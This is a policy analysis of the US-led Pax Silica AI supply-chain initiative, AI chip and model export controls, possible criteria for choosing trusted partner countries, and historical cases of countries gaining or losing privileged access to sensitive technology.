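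Three of the consortium's investors come from member countries, so here members are putting money in. In return, they would get a share in profitable projects and some influence over where factories go. That could be worth a good deal to a sovereign wealth fund, but it would do much less for Greece or Costa Rica unless one of the projects were located there.

The benefit most directly related to access is a "concierge" service that helps members buy American AI products. Its officials can introduce a Finnish ministry to Nvidia's sales team, for example, but they cannot give Nvidia an export licence. The Atlantic Council's analysts add that foreign companies appear unable to join the consortia that propose packages under the American AI Exports Program, which makes the program less attractive to members that have their own technology companies.

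### Chips and models

No document ties membership to access to chips or models. Such a tie could be a clause in the export regulations that exempts signatories from a licence requirement, like the exception the Diffusion rule gave to 18 favoured countries, but none of the three texts provides for one. *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026), from the Berlin think tank GPPi, describes Pax Silica, the exports program and the export controls as separate, parallel efforts. The State Department manages Pax Silica, and the Commerce Department manages the other two.

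The UAE has had more success obtaining chips than any other member, but Pax Silica was probably not the main cause. Commerce approved G42's first large purchase the month before the initiative began, and BIS gave other reasons, mainly military and financial, for the easier terms of July 2026. Signing may have helped the UAE a little, but a member without a trillion dollars to invest would probably not get the same result.

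The evidence on models is clearer. Fourteen foreign countries had signed the declaration by 12 June, and Commerce's order shut out their citizens along with everyone else's. Even Britain, a founding member, got no exemption. When The National asked about the restrictions at the June summit, a State Department representative replied that American dominance and the protection of critical technologies "are not mutually exclusive" and that the coalition rested on this understanding. The representative did not mention the pledge to endeavour to provide access.

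The six permissions that the hospital in Eindhoven relies on to use an American model also did not change when the Netherlands signed in June.

### The EU's signature

The EU joined Pax Silica while it was cut off by the June order. Commission officials were already preparing to sign when the order arrived, and they took it badly. "I would challenge you to find a more trusted partner than Europe," Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters, according to Euronews (2026). The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) announced the signing on 25 June, though Startmag's *All about Pax Silica, the American anti-China alliance for artificial intelligence* dates the accession two days earlier. Unlike the other lists, Startmag's also counts Italy as a member, perhaps because the Commission signed on behalf of the whole Union.

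The Commission said it expected more secure silicon supply chains, better coordination among trusted allies and new opportunities for European companies. It did not mention access to models. The Commission argued that international cooperation would contribute to the EU's technological sovereignty. Helberg, by contrast, called digital sovereignty "backward and counterproductive" in an essay that Asia Society's *ASEAN Hedges With Pax Silica* quotes, and urged countries to rely on strong partnerships with the United States.

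When Commerce eased its order over the following week, it put no European organisation on its list for Mythos, and it let Fable return for users everywhere, whether or not their governments had signed anything. Axios reported that an EU delegation was in the United States in early July to settle the scope of a separate technology dialogue, which was expected to cover frontier models. The two sides would not have needed to negotiate access again if the declaration had settled it.

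Five months after the EU joined the US-led Pax Silica, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen did not sound as if Europe's access had become more secure. In Paris in early December, she said that over the past year Europe had seen "the United States and China restrict access to advanced technologies", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* (2026). EU officials could reply that they signed for the sake of supply chains, and that it is unfair to judge the signature by whether it improved access, which it was never meant to do. They may also have earned goodwill for the dialogue, which outsiders cannot measure.

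### Is it mostly symbolic?

Elcano's analysts, who wrote before the EU joined, regard Pax Silica as a political message that creates no new semiconductor policy and gives a grand name to agreements that already existed. They think the message still has consequences because it divides the world into allies, who are part of the supply chain, and clients, who only buy from it. They predicted that allies would have priority in a disruption.

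The events of June contradict that prediction, at least for models. Commerce treated Japan, a founding signatory, the same as countries Helberg had never contacted. Elcano's analysts had also expected fears of renewed restrictions to fade as American technology companies gained influence over policy, but Anthropic's influence was not enough to prevent an order that left two of its models without customers. Their argument may hold up better for chips and minerals, where a shortage would force suppliers to choose whom to serve first, but no such shortage has tested it yet.

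Bean accepts many of the criticisms but thinks Pax Silica is the best forum available. He argues that no country can secure the whole supply chain alone, and that the initiative lets the United States combine one general declaration with separate agreements suited to each partner's strengths. He warns that the effort will fail if partners see no clear benefits, and he wanted specific investments, mineral contracts and money from Congress by the first anniversary in December 2026.

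Atlantic Council analysts think Pax Silica improves on the Diffusion rule in how it treats countries. The rule offended India, Singapore and the UAE by putting them in a lower group than Japan, whereas all four sign the same document in Pax Silica. The analysts want three additions: a fund for refining minerals in the countries that mine them, an agreement that lets skilled workers move between members, and common standards so that American AI products meet other countries' rules. The fund would help poorer members most, because without it they risk exporting ore and importing everything made from it.

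Bean's account of why a government would join is more persuasive, because joining requires little and a place in the discussions may be useful later. Elcano better describes what members have received so far, which is a few projects in preparation.

### China's objection

China's government objects to the grouping itself. Tseng reports that on 16 November Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokeswoman, called AI "a shared asset of humanity" and rejected ideological dividing lines and "exclusive groupings". Science and Technology Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, accused the signatories of building an "exclusive small circle" and of politicising and blockading the AI supply chain.

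The State Department has said since the launch that Pax Silica is not meant to isolate any one country, according to VOA (2026), and none of the three texts names China. That defence is weak, since the first declaration was aimed at "countries of concern" and most accounts say the initiative's purpose is to reduce reliance on China. The charge of exclusivity is also only partly right, because the group has grown from seven to 25 in half a year and includes Kazakhstan, which borders China. The initiative has not stopped the American and Chinese governments from talking either. In the week of the San Francisco signing, their officials were preparing to discuss how to warn each other of AI safety problems.

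The practical question for an importing country is whether China will penalize it for joining. According to Key4biz's analysis, the worry for Europe is that governments may have to coordinate controls against China, and bear the consequences for trade, without an equivalent guarantee of access to American technology. So far the declarations do not require members to restrict anything. The working groups could change that if they turn November's broad definitions into lists of what members should withhold from Chinese buyers.

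## By what criteria could partners be selected?

The Diffusion rule contains the nearest thing to a published test for trusted partners. It favours one group of countries because they have measures against diversion (the leak of chips to forbidden buyers) and because their firms are likely to use AI in ways that suit the United States and its allies. It sets no threshold that an applicant would have to meet on either criterion.

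Early in 2026 the Trump administration sent other agencies a draft replacement for the Diffusion rule to review, then withdrew it in March. Officials reportedly could not agree on how buyers should qualify or how to treat allies, according to *Verifying the Stack* (2026), a white paper from the consulting firm Alvarez & Marsal. Yet the export control statute that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) cited in the Diffusion rule calls for rules that are "transparent, predictable, and timely".

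Official texts, deals and proposals contain at least ten possible criteria. Some, most clearly secure data centres, would make theft or misuse less likely even if the producer state gained nothing else from them. Others, such as a pledge to build factories in Ohio, only give the producer state something in return for access. Several do both to some degree.

### Criteria that reduce the danger

Secure data centres protect chips and model weights from theft, and how much security a partner needs depends on what it receives. In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a RUSI paper, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) rated the risks of different kinds of access, counting a risk as high if an attack would be much harder without that access. Someone who can only send questions to a model poses a high risk of getting round its safeguards but a medium risk of stealing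 it, since a thief would have to rebuild the model from its answers. Someone who can read the weights poses a high risk of theft, and someone who can change them could also remove the safeguards permanently.

The matrix covers outside testers of closed models and excludes governments. It is a rough guide because its ratings, which drew on 39 experts, are described as indicative and the work had Google's support. Applied to countries, it suggests that a state needs a guarded data centre if it wants the weights on its own soil, but not if its hospitals only query a model over the internet.

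Inspectors can measure security fairly well by counting chips, reading access logs and checking that old passwords have expired. An operator could improve security for an inspection and relax it afterwards, which is why Alvarez & Marsal wants continuous monitoring by an independent party. The firm has an interest in this. It discloses that it is the approved security consultant for a Saudi supercomputer and would like such consultants to have a permanent role. Security tests favour rich countries and those where American cloud companies already build.

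Enforcement against smuggling and re-export was half of BIS's test in 2025, and it is much harder to measure. Epoch AI, which the consultants cite, estimates that smugglers had moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalent chips to mainland China by the end of 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, is about a third of China's AI computing power. The high estimate is more than five times the low one, so nobody can say with confidence how much passed through any one country.

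Chip seizures are a misleading measure of how well a country enforces export controls, because a customs service that never looks for smuggled chips will report none. Officials would learn more from the number of trained inspectors, visits to buyers after delivery, and prosecutions. A government could still game these measures by passing a strict law and hiring nobody to apply it. Judging countries on enforcement also favours those with little transit trade over hubs such as Singapore, even when the hub is honest. Officials cannot rely on alliance instead. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged people linked to a large server maker with sending billions of dollars' worth of AI servers to China, and Alvarez & Marsal describe the alleged route as running through allied jurisdictions.

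Partners could be selected by whether their export controls match America's, so that a buyer refused by one country cannot get the same goods from another. Officials can compare control lists quickly, but a partner could copy the American list and then grant nearly every licence, so they would have to compare licensing decisions too. The UAE promised in 2025 to bring its security rules closer to America's. *Allies and partners*, an Atlantic Council brief (Scott and Pan, 2026), reports that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan goes wider and tells agencies to design an alliance for aligning export controls. The criterion suits countries that already have export control specialists and few sales to China. Matching every American control could be expensive for the Netherlands and ASML. Matching controls also benefit American companies, because foreign competitors can no longer take the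 sales that American controls forbid.

A partner government's respect for rights affects what it might do with the technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) named mass surveillance among the dangers that justified the Diffusion rule, alongside cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction, but did not turn this concern into a test for countries. BIS addressed rights more narrowly in the review of less powerful chips bound for China and other embargoed destinations, telling officials to check whether a buyer had military or intelligence ties that raised human rights concerns.

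Partners could be selected by their respect for rights. Published ratings of political freedom would give a rough measure of this, and court rulings on surveillance would give a better one. A government could evade both by having a private contractor buy the chips and run the surveillance system. A serious rights test would favour liberal democracies and count heavily against the Gulf monarchies, which may be why Washington has not included one in its deals with them.

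A partner's ability to test models and use them well also reduces danger. Skilled testers can find faults that the developer missed, and skilled engineers can repair the software that runs their country's power grid before attackers get the same model. Trump's June 2026 order gives partners early access for defending critical infrastructure, which implies some competence, but its public text does not specify how much. BIS's two tests did not consider this ability. Scott and Pan want the United States and Britain to share their evaluation results, and want the existing international network of testing bodies to admit more countries whose digital ministries measure AI.

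Officials could count the evaluations a country has published, or how many reported software flaws its hospitals repair within a month. The second measure is harder to fake, since any government can open a small institute to publish evaluations. Britain would do very well by this measure, but most countries would do badly, partly because their engineers have not had early access to frontier systems to learn from.

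### Criteria with a mixed purpose

A treaty alliance is the easiest criterion to check and nearly impossible to game. An ally is also less likely to use the technology against the United States and more likely to share intelligence about those who would. But a mutual defence treaty does not affect whether port inspectors catch smuggled goods. The Bureau of Industry and Security did not give treaties as a reason for its choice in 2025, and its list bears this out, since it includes Ireland and Taiwan, which have no mutual defence treaty with the United States, and omits Poland, which does. An alliance test would favour Poland and Portugal, and would exclude India however well it guarded its data centres.

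Partners could be selected by whether they limit their ties with a rival producer. This protects security if those ties could cause leaks, as when a Chinese company maintains the network inside a data centre full of American chips. If the only effect is to replace a Chinese supplier with an American one, the requirement serves commercial interests. BIS applied this criterion to data-centre operators, and G42 met it by removing Chinese equipment. Inspectors can list the equipment at one site, but a company can evade the limits by selling it to a sister firm or buying more under another brand.

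Almost every country would fail a test for Chinese technology if it were applied to the whole country. In April 2026 Huawei's cloud business began offering AI models in nine more countries, including Singapore, Saudi Arabia and the UAE, according to Alvarez & Marsal. Two of those three belong to Pax Silica. The test favours countries that never bought much from China, and these are usually rich and already close to Washington.

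Partners could be selected for what they contribute to the supply chain, a criterion based on what the United States needs. In *Why Singapore is the only Southeast Asian country in Pax Silica* (Ang, 2025), the economist Ruben Durante explains the choice of first members by what each one supplies, much as the Atlantic Council's analysts did, though he credits Britain with standards and intelligence and Israel with AI and defence research. Singapore makes about a tenth of the world's chips, and he also cites its governance and logistics. This is Durante's interpretation, and the declaration itself sets no entry test. His explanation also doesn't account for why Malaysia, which has a chip industry too, was not among the founders.

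One criterion is a country's importance to the AI supply chain. This is usually measured by market share, though the time it would take to replace the supplier is a better measure. A working chip factory is hard to fake, but governments can announce factories that never open or count goods that only pass through their countries. Choosing partners this way improves security slightly, because a supplier that depends on American customers could lose them if it lets chips leak. But it mostly rewards the few countries that control a bottleneck. Scott and Pan want to include more countries by building joint American and allied systems, and they list chip manufacturing, fast memory, open models and critical minerals as American weak spots that allies could fill.

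### Criteria that set a price

One possible criterion is how much a country invests in the producer state. BIS cited more than a trillion dollars of Emirati investment when it eased the UAE's export status in July 2026. That investment does not make the chips in Abu Dhabi any safer. An investor with assets in Texas arguably has more to lose by cheating, but so does any large trading partner.

Partners could be selected by how much they invest. Money spent is a better measure than money pledged, because a government can announce an old plan again, stretch it over a decade or count ordinary purchases towards the total. Either measure favours states with large investment funds, and a country such as Greece cannot compete with them.

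Choosing partners that regulate AI lightly serves American companies, which would rather sell one product everywhere. The signatories of the June 2026 AI statement endorsed light regulation, and Scott and Pan report that America's AI partnership with India includes "pro-innovation regulation". Neither the statement nor the partnership makes access to chips or models depend on it. A government can easily satisfy the criterion by signing a statement and keeping its laws, as EU members must. If the criterion were enforced, it would favour the Gulf states and India over Europe. It could also increase danger, because European officials get their power to examine models from the EU's AI Act.

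Compatible regulation is a better criterion than light regulation. Scott and Pan propose that the United States and its allies write security standards together, so that a product that passes in one country need not start again in the next. They apply the same idea to laws that keep data inside a country, where proof of encryption and access controls might satisfy a government that now insists on local storage. A country with strict rules could still qualify under this criterion. Compatibility is also easier to measure, because an auditor can test a product against a shared standard, while what counts as "light" regulation is a matter of opinion.

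### Three invented countries

Aldia is a US treaty ally with good customs officers, able testers and a strict AI law, but it makes no chips. Belmora has cheap energy and a huge state investment fund, but it has no alliance with the United States and its telephone networks are full of Chinese equipment. Corvia makes a machine that is essential to chip factories and cooperates with American forces without a treaty, but it barely inspects what leaves its ports.

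Suppose an American official scores each of them from 0 (worst) to 3 (best). Higher scores for regulation mean lighter rules.

| Criterion | Aldia | Belmora | Corvia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty alliance | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Security of data centres and weights | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Enforcement against smuggling | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Matching export controls | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Limits on Chinese ties | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Supply-chain contribution | 0 | 2 | 3 |
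| Investment in the United States | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Light regulation | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Respect for rights | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Ability to test and use models | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Each official gives half the total weight to the criteria they favour and divides the other half evenly among the rest. A security-first official favours data-centre security, enforcement, matching controls and limits on Chinese ties. A contribution-first official favours the supply chain and investment, and an alliance-first official favours only the treaty. Aldia's four security scores average 2.5 and its other six average 1.67, so its security-first result is the midpoint, 2.08.

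| Weighting | Aldia | Belmora | Corvia | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security-first | 2.08 | 1.67 | 1.46 | Aldia, Belmora, Corvia |
| Contribution-first | 1.44 | 2.00 | 1.69 | Belmora, Corvia, Aldia |
| Alliance-first | 2.44 | 0.94 | 1.28 | Aldia, Corvia, Belmora |

The order of the countries changes with each weighting, even though the countries themselves stay the same. Aldia falls from first to last when the official starts to give weight to contributions, and Belmora ranks first, second or third depending on the weighting.

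Small decisions within a weighting can also change the ranking. If the contribution-first official drops investment and counts only the supply chain, Corvia comes first with 2.17 and Belmora second with 1.83. The choice between the maker of an essential machine and a rich investor therefore depends on whether officials count money as a contribution, which they could settle quietly in a footnote.

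The countries also differ in what they can do to improve their rank. Under the security-first weighting, Corvia would rise from last to second if it brought its customs service up to Aldia's standard. Belmora would score 2.04, almost level with Aldia, if it replaced its Chinese equipment and cut its other Chinese ties. These changes would make chips harder to steal or divert. Under the contribution-first weighting, Aldia could climb from last to second by investing as heavily as Belmora, but this would not make data centres any safer. Under the alliance-first weighting, Belmora can do very little, since the United States decides whom it signs treaties with.

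Adding up scores also lets strength on one criterion hide weakness on another. Belmora's money offsets its Chinese networks, and Corvia's machines offset its open ports. An official worried about smuggling should set a minimum for each security criterion before adding up the scores. With a minimum of 1, only Aldia passes. Belmora fails on Chinese ties and Corvia on enforcement, so each would know what to fix.

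The minimum standard should vary with the kind of access, following the logic of the RUSI matrix. Corvia's weak customs controls matter a great deal for a shipment of 50,000 chips but hardly at all for a Corvian hospital that uses a model over the internet. If officials applied a single test to both and Corvia failed it, the hospital would be denied access because of a risk it does not create.

### Country, company or site

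All of Belmora's Chinese equipment may be in its telephone networks, with none in its newest data centre. That data centre's eligibility would then depend on whether officials assess the country, the operator or the building.

Judging by country takes the least administrative work. Officials make one decision for each government, and a small buyer in an approved country fills in few forms or none. The hospital in Eindhoven could never afford an individual review, so a general permission for the Netherlands is worth more to it than any scheme for trusted companies. But judging by country treats careful and careless operators the same, and it insults the governments that get a lower rating. A company from an embargoed country can also evade the restrictions by buying through a subsidiary in an approved one. The Diffusion rule's check on parent companies was already a step towards judging companies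 rather than countries.

A company test applies to whoever controls the technology, wherever that company builds. But a data centre may involve several companies: one that owns the chips, another that operates them, a third that guards the building and a fourth that manages the logins. Under the Diffusion rule, the owner had to apply and name the others, and if a different company operated the chips, that company needed its own authorisation. An approved global operator also had to give BIS 180 days' notice before sending chips to a new data centre.

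Amazon or Microsoft can carry the burden of company approval, but a regional cloud company in Portugal might not be able to. Company approval therefore tends to push importing countries towards American operators, even where a local one is just as careful. The host government also loses influence, because the approval belongs to the company, which can take its chips and plans to another country. Officials have to watch for changes in ownership as well.

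Judging individual sites comes closest to the actual risk, since thieves steal chips and weights from particular buildings. In Saudi Arabia, for example, King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST) runs AI chips in its Shaheen III supercomputer under American licence conditions. According to Alvarez & Marsal, that part of the machine ranked 22nd in the world in June 2026 and operated under what may be the most demanding compliance terms for any AI system. The university already had a committee that had reviewed research computing since 2009, and it expanded that committee's work to include screening uses and controlling AI models.

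The consultants paid to work on the KAUST project present it as proof that strict checks do not slow a site down, though they concede that one well-funded university is thin evidence. KAUST and G42 both had backing from their heads of state, years to plan, individually negotiated licence terms and constant expert advice. Most applicants will have none of these. If every data centre needed such treatment, the US Commerce Department would soon have a backlog, and countries with the fewest lawyers would wait longest.

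Physical security at a data centre does not keep out remote users. American and Singaporean authorities have investigated a Southeast Asian cloud company over whether it helped Chinese customers get advanced chips, possibly by renting the chips out over the internet. Inspectors would have to check a site's customer list as well as its physical security.

When people use a model through an interface, the customer's account is the nearest equivalent to a foreign site that could be inspected. Hurel and colleagues found that stolen logins and forgotten accounts add to the danger at every level of access, and they recommend credentials that expire automatically. Account checks cost far less than a data-centre inspection. They would also have been more precise than the nationality test in Commerce's June 2026 order, which Anthropic could not apply.

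The sensible arrangement combines several criteria. A country's general standing could determine whether it can make ordinary purchases and use models day to day, with company vetting for anyone who wants to hold model weights and site inspections for the largest groups of chips. Alvarez & Marsal recommend something similar, with the full set of checks for very large or state-run projects and light checks for routine sales in trusted markets. The political drawback is that a government could not announce that its country had become a trusted partner, only that ordinary purchases could continue and that particular data centres had passed inspection.

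## How have countries won or lost standing?

Neither producer state has published a test for becoming a trusted partner in AI. Countries' standing, meaning how secure their place among the partners is, has risen and fallen for reasons such as the end of a trade dispute or suspicion of smuggling. The AI cases are recent and mostly unresolved. Arms sales and nuclear trade have a longer record of countries gaining privileged access, losing it and trying to get it back.

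### India's ten weeks outside Pax Silica

India was not among the first countries to sign the Pax Silica declaration on 12 December 2025. It was then in a trade dispute with the United States, which charged a 25 percent "reciprocal" tariff on Indian goods and another 25 percent as a penalty for buying Russian oil.

The American ambassador, Sergio Gor, invited India to join in January, according to Deccan Herald's *Pax Silica Alliance* (2026). Early in February the two governments announced an interim trade deal that removed the penalty and cut the other tariff to 18 percent, according to The Indian Express' *India and US broaden cooperation on critical minerals supply chain* (2026). On 4 February India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, attended a critical minerals meeting in Washington. Officials signed the declaration and a bilateral statement on AI in New Delhi on 20 February.

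The Indian Express editorial *With Pax Silica and AI Opportunity Partnership* (2026) treats the signing as the logical result of the easing tariff dispute. The dates fit, but Washington did not insist on a finished deal. Gor's invitation came before the trade agreement, and on the day India signed, he said that negotiators still had a few points to settle.

India joined Pax Silica mainly as a large customer that shares the United States' worry about China. Its engineers and mineral processing, which Gor praised at the signing (Mohan, 2026, *India joins US-led Pax Silica initiative to bolster AI, mineral security*), were lesser reasons. India imports all of its cobalt, lithium and nickel, and its factories ran short of rare-earth magnets in late 2025 after China began requiring export licenses.

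India has given up little for membership. In March 2026 the government eased its limits on investment from neighbouring countries, including China, and promised decisions within 60 days in sectors such as electronic components and rare-earth magnets. Washington still signed a minerals framework with India in May and the San Francisco Declaration in November. India has also gained only modestly, because joining changed no American rule on chips or models. A new quarrel could damage the relationship again, but Washington would have little to withdraw.

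### Malaysia and the suspected diversion

Malaysia had more to lose because it has attracted many of Southeast Asia's new data centres. Chen explains in *Forget tariffs. New US chip rules are the bigger concern* that until November 2026 American firms could sell advanced chips to companies in the region, which could then rent the computing power to Chinese customers.

Suspicion centres on Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company, and its Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix. Megaspeed reportedly bought $4.8 billion worth of Nvidia chips between June 2024 and February 2026, according to Malaysiakini's *Cops probing alleged Nvidia chip diversion since April 2025, says Saifuddin*. Critics accuse it of renting computing power to Chinese customers, which was often legal, although BIS now says this always required a licence if a Chinese company was the main user. They also allege that somebody shipped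 the servers on to China, which American rules forbid. Megaspeed denies illicit trading and says that American and Malaysian officials, and Nvidia, inspected it and found nothing wrong.

For a long time there was little public evidence that chips had left Malaysia. Police opened an investigation in April 2025, but in November 2026 the home minister, Saifuddin Nasution Ismail, would not say whether it had confirmed the allegations (The Straits Times, *Malaysia probing alleged Nvidia AI chip diversion since April 2025*, 2026). Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said there was no evidence that Megaspeed's hardware had left the country (Tom's Hardware, *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*).

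Then, on 30 November, the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte said it had used serial numbers to trace a server rack in a Shanghai data centre. The rack held 72 of Nvidia's restricted Blackwell chips. Gigabyte had shipped it legally to a Malaysian customer as a sample in late 2025, according to The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026). This is strong evidence that the route exists, but very weak evidence of how many chips have taken it. Gigabyte did not name the buyer, so its statement does not prove that Speedmatrix was responsible.

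BIS had already released a rule on 16 November requiring a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil. The rule took effect three days later. BIS said these countries presented an unacceptable risk of diversion. Companies with an American parent are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners to pause shipments of AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries.

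A scandal at Nvidia probably hastened the rule rather than causing it, since The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) calls the rule "long-awaited". Four days before the release, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned over reports of an affair with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive whom American officials reportedly suspect of spying for China. Singapore says it did not investigate her for espionage, and Chen reports that Jensen Huang has since returned to Nvidia.

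BIS formally repealed the Diffusion rule in the same rule, so Polish and Swiss companies no longer depend on officials choosing not to enforce it. Poland and Malaysia were in the same middle group in January 2025, but Malaysian companies now need a licence for H100s and Polish companies do not.

Malaysia's government had begun to tighten its own controls before the American rule. Since July 2025, anyone exporting or transshipping high-performance American AI chips from Malaysia has needed a permit, according to CNA's *Malaysia says probing Megaspeed subsidiary over possible AI chip diversion*. Importing them does not require one. But the Rakyat Post reports that the government admits it has no specific law to stop re-exports. This is probably because the permit rule only affects exporters who apply, and customs officers cannot tell that chips are missing if they never recorded them.

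Malaysian ministers are now drafting a law to close that gap by requiring data centre operators to disclose who they are, where their sites are, how much electricity they use and how many AI processors they import (*Malaysia To Review Alleged NVIDIA Chip Re-Exports, Draft Data Centre Law*). The trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, has also asked Nvidia to name its Malaysian buyers, and the ministry has told operators using advanced chips to follow the American rule.

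It is uncertain whether any of this will restore Malaysia's position. BIS is taking comments on the rule until 19 January 2027. A&O Shearman's summary describes how the Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list, but no procedure for removing one. Closer cooperation also carries political risk in Malaysia. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister* reports that an opposition member of parliament asked during a budget debate whether the country's trade agreement with the United States would oblige it to join sanctions on China, its largest trading partner. One article of that agreement deals with aligning Malaysia's controls with American ones.

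### Singapore's cooperation

Singapore did most of what Malaysia is now promising, and BIS put both countries on the same list. Singapore is a founding member of Pax Silica and signed the San Francisco Declaration within a day of the rule's release. Its police and customs began investigating Megaspeed in February 2025, and that June the government let BIS officials inspect the company's goods and documents, according to The Straits Times' *S'pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*. Prosecutors have since charged five people and six companies in a related case that involves the purchase of 917 servers.

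Trade figures help explain BIS's concern. In 2025 Nvidia reported that Singapore accounted for 22 percent of its revenue, but only 1 percent of the chips were used there. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong says that most of the rest go straight to buyers elsewhere without entering the country. His government can track the chips inside Singapore's data centres, but it knows much less about orders that Singaporean companies place for delivery abroad.

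Investigators could not always get the information they needed from the United States either. CNA's *Singapore seeks to ensure 'trusted access' to AI infrastructure under US restrictions* reports that Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, said investigators had sought help from Supermicro, the American server maker, and received very little. She had told American officials about this. A government can lose standing over transactions whose records are in another country.

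Local companies bear most of the burden. Singtel, the national telecoms company, needs a licence for chips that an American competitor in the same building can get without one, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs could give American data centre operators an edge*. Singtel expects little effect, because its AI service is mainly for public bodies and two-thirds of its planned capacity is already installed. Singapore offered to help with more American checks and asked for "trusted access" for its companies, but had not secured an exemption by early December.

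### Australia, Britain and the AUKUS exemption

Australia and Britain gained standing by changing their own rules in return for a defined reward. Under AUKUS, their 2021 security pact with the United States, the three governments share submarine technology and other advanced military systems. American arms-export rules slowed this sharing, because most transfers, even to close allies, needed a State Department licence, and only Canada had a broad exemption.

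In December 2023 Congress told the State Department to exempt Australia and Britain from arms-export licensing if it found that their export controls were comparable to America's and that they exempted American exporters in return. In April 2024 the department found that they had not yet met these conditions. It approved both countries that August, and the exemption took effect on 1 September.

Australia passed a law making it a crime to give controlled military technology to many foreigners inside Australia without a permit, similar to the American rules on "deemed exports". Offenders face up to ten years in prison. Australian universities feared that ordinary work with foreign colleagues could become illegal, and the government added exceptions for fundamental research and for citizens of a list of friendly countries. Britain had already tightened its secrecy offences in 2023. It also issued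 a general licence that lets approved companies send many defence goods to Australia and the United States without applying each time.

The bargain worked because each government knew what it had to do and what it would get. But Congress had named the two countries in advance, so Japan could not have obtained the same exemption by copying Australia's law. The State Department also excluded a list of sensitive technologies, and companies need approval before they can use the exemption.

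The exemption survived the change of American administration in January 2025, partly because it is based in statute. But it covers arms, and it did not protect Australians and Britons in June 2026, when the Commerce Department used a different law to cut them off from Fable.

### India's nuclear waiver

India won a far more contentious exception by accepting inspection. In 1974 it tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. In response, the main exporters of nuclear technology formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which sets rules on whom its members may supply. From 1992 the group's members refused to sell reactors and fuel to almost any country without nuclear-weapon status under the Non-Proliferation Treaty unless that country put all its nuclear facilities under international inspection. India had never signed the treaty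 and kept a weapons programme, so it could not qualify.

President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh agreed on a way round this in 2005. India would separate its civilian nuclear plants from its military ones and open the civilian ones, which included 14 of its 22 reactors, to inspection by the UN's International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). India also promised to tighten its export laws, keep its voluntary halt to nuclear testing and not spread the technology for making weapons material.

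The IAEA's board approved India's inspection agreement in August 2008. On 6 September the suppliers' group, which then had 45 members and decided by consensus, granted the waiver. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand resisted until the last days and agreed only after India repeated its promise on nuclear testing.

India needed American backing to get its waiver from the Nuclear Suppliers Group, although its own commitments made the waiver defensible. The Bush administration wanted India as a partner against a rising China and hoped to sell it reactors. Pakistan, which also has nuclear weapons and has not signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, wanted similar treatment and did not get it. Critics objected that the group had made an exception for one country without setting a standard that others could meet.

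India's waiver from the Nuclear Suppliers Group has lasted partly because withdrawing it would need consensus, so one friendly supplier, such as Russia, could block the attempt. American law would end US nuclear cooperation if India tested another weapon, but India could still ask other countries for fuel. It has bought uranium from Kazakhstan, Russia and Canada. India's standing is still incomplete, since China has opposed its bid to join the group.

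### Turkey and the F-35

Turkey lost its place in the program to develop the F-35, an American stealth fighter, after buying from Russia despite repeated American warnings. It had joined in 2002 as the seventh foreign partner and planned to buy 100 of the aircraft. Turkish companies came to make more than 900 of the components, according to Bianet's *Turkey may finally get F-35s a decade after it turned to Russia*.

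In 2017 Turkey agreed to buy the S-400, a Russian air defence system, for about $2.5 billion. It said Western suppliers had not offered acceptable terms. The Pentagon feared operating the system near the F-35 would help Russia learn how to detect the aircraft. In December 2018 the United States approved a possible sale of the Patriot system to Turkey, but Turkey went ahead with the Russian purchase. Turkey also proposed a joint technical group to examine the risk to the F-35, but Washington refused. The first S-400 shipment arrived on 12 July 2019, and five days later the Trump administration announced Turkey's removal from the F-35 programme.

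Getting back into the F-35 programme has been much harder for Turkey. In December 2019 Congress barred the Pentagon from transferring F-35s, their parts or technical data to Turkey. The defence and state secretaries can grant an exception only after certifying to Congress in writing the position on the S-400s, according to Enikos' *Τουρκικά ΜΜΕ για F-35* (2026). Six aircraft built for Turkey remain in storage in the United States. Turkey has paid about $1.4 billion for them, Politis' *Σε διαπραγματεύσεις ΗΠΑ-Τουρκία για παράδοση F35* reports.

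President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan asked Vladimir Putin in December 2025 about returning Turkey's S-400s, according to Bloomberg's sources. The American ambassador reportedly expected a solution within four to six months, but none came in that time. In July 2026 Trump said he would lift US sanctions on Turkey's arms-buying agency, but he said only that an F-35 sale was something to consider (Straight Arrow News' *Trump to lift Turkey sanctions, but F-35 sale still faces hurdles* (2026)).

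Around 1 December he went further, telling reporters, "We're going to get Turkey the F-35s." Turkey had agreed to give up ownership of the S-400s, and Azerbaijan, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates have come up as possible recipients. The American secretaries of state and defence must first verify the transfer, and Russia says it must approve any new owner. Turkey wants to finish the transfer quickly, before the Democrats take control of Congress, according to HuffPost Greece's *Τραμπ* (2026).

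One administration removed Turkey within a week. The president who removed it now wants it back, but its return depends on the White House, Congress and Moscow as well as on Turkey.

### What the importing state controls

| Cause | Example | Effect on standing | How much the importing state controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing its laws | Australia and Britain, 2024 | Gain | The laws, but not whether they count |
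| Accepting inspection | India, 2008; Singapore, 2025 | Gain for India, none yet for Singapore | The inspection, but not the reward |
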